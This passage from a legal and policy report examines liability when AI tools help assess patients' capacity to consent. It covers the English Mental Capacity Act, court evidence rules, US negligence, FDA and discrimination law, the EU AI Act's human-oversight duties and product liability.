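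A tool's output might still be enough evidence in some cases. Section 5 does not restrict the kind of evidence a clinician may use, and what counts as a reasonable step depends on the circumstances. If a patient is barely conscious and needs treatment within minutes, a doctor may have to act on whatever evidence she has.

A rating based on records would probably not be enough to assess a patient who can hold a conversation. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires all practicable steps to help him decide before anyone treats him as unable to, and a doctor who reads a score and never speaks to him has taken none of those steps. Section 2 also rules out findings of incapacity based merely on age, appearance, or a condition that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions. In the Turkish guardianship study, diagnosis alone predicted most of the board's recommendations, but an English doctor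 who relied only on a model that worked this way would have no proper basis for believing that a patient lacked capacity, even if she was often right.

METHAD lets users rate a patient as "moderately" or "marginally" capable, but English law has no such categories. If a doctor enters "moderately capable" and the program recommends treatment because the expected benefit is large, section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects her only if she believes that the patient probably lacks capacity for this decision, whatever the program's score. MedEthEx cannot support that belief either, because it assumes that the patient has capacity.

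A tool can also weaken a clinician's position. A clinician complies with section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* if she follows the steps it sets out and reasonably believes that her decision is in the patient's best interests. Those steps include considering the relevant circumstances she is aware of. If the hospital's software has warned her that the patient's confusion may be temporary, that possibility is one of those circumstances. A court might then find her decision to treat him at once less reasonable than if she had not seen the warning.

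The most defensible way to use a decision-support tool is as one piece of evidence among several. A doctor could report that a patient failed to follow three explanations, that his nurse had noticed the same difficulty, and that a program scoring the recorded interview gave a consistent result. Her belief that he lacks capacity would still be reasonable without the program's result.

### AI in evidence to the courts

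When a dispute reaches court, the judge has to decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the patient lacks capacity under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A clinician only needs a reasonable belief that the patient lacks capacity, so she may not be liable for treating him even if the court finds that he had it.

The Court of Protection is the specialist court for these cases, and assessors usually set out their findings for it on form COP3. In March 2026, barristers at 39 Essex Chambers advised that using AI to complete assessments of capacity or best interests, beyond transcribing the interview, is "profoundly problematic", even with a human in the loop. They added that until the courts have ruled on AI in such material, relying on it carries significant legal risk, especially if the assessor does not disclose its use. This is the opinion of specialist lawyers and is not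 binding, but a clinician who ignored it would find it difficult to claim that she had not been warned of the risk.

The line between recording an assessment and drawing conclusions from it is clear in principle, but practitioners may not notice when software crosses it. In *The Use of AI Transcription in Assessments*, an online discussion among practitioners, one contributor said that her authority used a tool for capacity assessments and that she did not believe it drew conclusions. Another then posted a test passage that quoted a woman who kept deferring to other people, and included the inference that she had "some difficulty in independently weighing the information and making a decision". The quoted conversation also included the question "should we go with what son thinks?", so the woman may have been following the assessor's lead. The first contributor replied that her tool's output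 was more like the test passage than a plain transcript. A forum exchange is weak evidence of how common this is, but it shows how software can put a finding on one part of the legal test into what a practitioner thinks of as her notes.

The most closely related judgment concerns children rather than capacity. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes *Cornwall County Council v M*, in which an independent social worker had used Microsoft's CoPilot to help write parenting and kinship assessments. She said she had made limited use of it, had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But later reports still contained the software's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The judge saw no significant issue with using it for transcription,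 grammar and spelling. He also held that an expert's existing duty to account for third parties' involvement in a report could extend to AI.

That reasoning would easily apply to an expert's report on capacity. The case also gives reason for caution about statements of responsibility, because the social worker's assurance that she had reviewed her work did not show that she had checked the later reports.

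The other useful family case is *M v F* (2026), in which a father objected to a welfare report prepared using an undisclosed assessment tool. The judge dismissed his application but, according to Harcourt Chambers' *Sam Elliott in M v F*, questioned whether it was fair to rely on unpublished tools that the parties and the court cannot properly scrutinise. A patient could make the same objection to a commercial capacity score, because his lawyer can ask a psychiatrist why she thought his insight was poor but cannot question a score in the same way.

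New rules may require expert witnesses in England and Wales to declare their use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts there, proposed in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), that experts should explain any use beyond administrative tasks and name the tool. The report cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses, of whom 20% had used AI in that role. The council also worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the final version, published in October, would still require experts to declare their use of AI, in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements.

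The interim report's proposals are recommendations, and the Court of Protection has its own procedural rules. If that court adopted something similar, a social worker who based her statement on an AI summary might be unable to make the declaration. The exemption for transcription would also need to be narrower, because transcription errors can reverse what a patient said. An expert who used automatic transcription should at least disclose it and say whether she checked the quoted answers against the audio.

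### Negligence and discrimination in the United States

American law on consent varies by state. The treating clinician ordinarily judges whether a patient can make a treatment decision, while a court decides whether the patient is legally incompetent. The United States has no national equivalent of section 5, although many states protect clinicians who rely in good faith on a surrogate's decision.

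A patient who sues for negligence must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. Experts usually testify about what a reasonable clinician would have done. They would consider advice from a decision-support tool as one of the circumstances, and neither following nor ignoring it is automatically negligent.

Suppose a program wrongly rates the man with the infection as lacking capacity, and the doctor treats him by force without talking to him. Having relied on the program will not help her much if experts agree that any reasonable doctor would have talked to him. Now suppose the program correctly rates him as lacking capacity, but she interviews him carefully, disagrees and accepts his refusal. If he dies, his family will cite the rating against her. As long as few hospitals use such tools, an expert could hardly say that good practice required her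 to follow it. That might change if the tools became routine and proved more accurate than doctors. No reported American decision appears to deal with an AI assessment of treatment capacity, so these are predictions from ordinary negligence law.

Discrimination law adds a duty that arises before anyone is harmed. Under a federal rule issued in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, health care providers that receive federal funds may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes non-automated tools, so it can cover a paper capacity questionnaire as well as a language model. From May 2025, the rule also required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

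A capacity tool will almost always use age and cognitive disability as inputs, because both appear throughout the records. The rule does not ban the tool for using them, but a hospital would have to ask, for example, whether it rates patients as confused when they are deaf or have lost their speech after a stroke. Race is harder to monitor. A model that infers race from other data may have no input that measures it, so the hospital's search could miss the problem even though the general ban on discrimination still applies. Comparing the tool's ratings across groups of patients would be a better check than reading its list of inputs.

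### When American law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it displays or analyses medical information
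- it supports recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

There is a good case that MedEthEx falls outside device law, because advice on whether to accept a refusal neither diagnoses nor treats a disease. Even if a regulator disagreed, the program would probably meet the four conditions, since a clinician can work through its rule by hand. METHAD is closer to the boundary because it recommends for or against a particular treatment. A clinician can see its weights, but its 54 connections interact over repeated steps and are hard to review at a bedside.

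The maker's stated purpose would matter a great deal for a system that itself assesses capacity. Incapacity is a legal and functional finding, not a disease, so a maker might argue that its product diagnoses nothing. That argument is weak if the product detects dementia or delirium as part of its assessment. A model that reasons from a written summary might qualify for the exclusion if it quoted the evidence for each ability. A model that analysed a patient's voice or face for signs of impairment could fail the first condition, and a chatbot that gave its conclusion directly to patients would fail the third.

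The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because the model's written justification may not reflect how it reached its answer. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. This change is unlikely to help much with borderline capacity, where experts disagree about the answer. The FDA does not appear to have ruled on either kind of tool.

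### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI to prevent harm and deals with compensation separately. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) explains that the AI Act is a safety law and affects liability only indirectly, by assigning duties. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

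Under Article 14, the provider, usually the maker, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital using a capacity tool could reasonably read this as a duty to stop staff from entering a three-line note as the tool's input.

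Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight work in practice. They imagine a clinic that buys a very accurate system, reduces its doctors to checking the output, and then gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. The doctors would only have time to approve the output. There would be almost no oversight, even though a doctor was formally named as the overseer, and that doctor could become what other writers have called a "liability sponge". They recommend training doctors and giving them enough time to evaluate the output. They doubt that explanations of the output would solve the problem alone, since doctors do not always use them well.

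Whether a consent tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. The table applies the Act's categories to tools in this field, but no court or regulator appears to have confirmed these classifications.

| Tool | Possible route to high-risk status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics advisor such as METHAD | It is a medical device that needs outside certification | Whether ethical advice about treatment has a medical purpose |
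| Program that rates treatment capacity | The same | Whether it diagnoses impairment or only applies a legal test |
| Model that drafts guardianship opinions | It helps a court to interpret facts and apply the law | Whether it works on the court's behalf or only for the medical experts |
| Note-taking tool in social care | A public authority uses it to evaluate eligibility for essential services | Whether it only performs a narrow or preparatory task |
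| Avatar that looks for fear in a patient's face or voice | It recognises emotions | Whether that is part of its intended purpose |

The EU AI Act's original timetable applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A hospital therefore needs the current consolidated text, rather than the 2024 version, to know which duties apply to it.

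### Compensation for defective software in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so a program that a hospital already uses generally stays under the older rules. Member states must put the Directive into national law.

A person injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

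In the earlier example, a woman with breast cancer was threatened by her partner. If the hospital accepted her refusal on the advice of a program that had no question about pressure, her lawyer could argue that the program lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The maker would reply that it sold a tool for weighing treatment decisions, not for detecting coercion. The outcome would depend largely on the instructions and advertising. A maker that promised a "complete consent check" would be in a far weaker position than one that told clinicians to see every patient alone.

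The Directive offers much less to a patient who wrongly loses the right to decide. It compensates for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses, but not for the loss of a choice. If doctors wrongly rely on a program and cure the man by forcing on him the antibiotic he refused for religious reasons, he may have no claim against the program's maker unless the experience made him ill. His claim would be against the doctors or the hospital under national law, which also governs their negligence. In 2025, the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

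The Directive does not govern claims in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes similar strict liability for defective products. It is unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Act. A patient in England would probably have to prove that the maker was negligent, or sue the hospital and leave it to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

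### What professional bodies expect

Professional regulators mostly place responsibility on the person who uses the tool. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American licensing boards, said that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

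This is fair for a doctor who had a real choice about using the tool, but it barely covers one whose hospital has built the tool into the admission form.

Social Work England's professional standards require social workers in England to keep accurate records, "documenting how I arrive at my decisions". This requirement is a more useful test for AI-assisted notes than whether each sentence is true. For example, a social worker might judge that a man could weigh the risks because of what he said about his mother's death. If the software's draft gave a different but plausible reason, she could approve a record that looked accurate but failed to document how she had decided.

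Employers' expectations can make this standard harder to meet. Professional Social Work Magazine reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors from transcription tools, and called for guidance with "clear accountability structures". The institute also found a manager who wanted to test whether the time saved would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. If the council fills all the saved time with other work, staff will have none left to check the tool's output.

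James Arrowsmith, a partner at a law firm, comments on the same research in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). He is concerned by reports that staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans, because the software may then be helping to make the decision rather than just recording the evidence. Writing notes can also be a time to reflect on a case, though he doubts that an exhausted social worker reflects much in the evening. He advises building time for reflection into the new way of working.

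NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI note-taking in clinics places more emphasis on the institution's responsibility, warning NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims arising from these products. It also distinguishes plain transcription from generative AI summaries, which are likely to make the product a medical device. This distinction is sensible because a summary involves choosing which of the patient's words matter.

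The table sets out how these duties divide. It combines English, American and EU law, so not every entry applies everywhere.

| | What they must do beforehand | What they may be liable for | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Take reasonable steps to assess capacity, help the patient to decide, check for pressure, and review any AI draft against what she saw and heard | Battery, if she treats without consent or other legal authority; negligence, if a poor assessment causes harm; professional discipline for inaccurate records | Whether a tool's output alone can justify a reasonable belief that a patient lacks capacity |
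| Institution | Check that the tool suits its intended use, train staff and give them time to overrule it, monitor errors and discrimination, and make sure that staff consult attorneys | Its employees' negligence; its own failures in organising care; costs for breaching the Mental Capacity Act; penalties for discrimination or for breaking AI rules | How much responsibility moves to the hospital when its workload makes real oversight impossible |
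| Maker | Define the intended use, test for foreseeable errors, state the tool's limits, design it for human oversight, and obtain device approval where required | Defective products, including software under the new EU rules; negligence; breach of contract with the hospital; regulatory penalties | Whether an ethics advisor or capacity tool is defective if it has no question about coercion |
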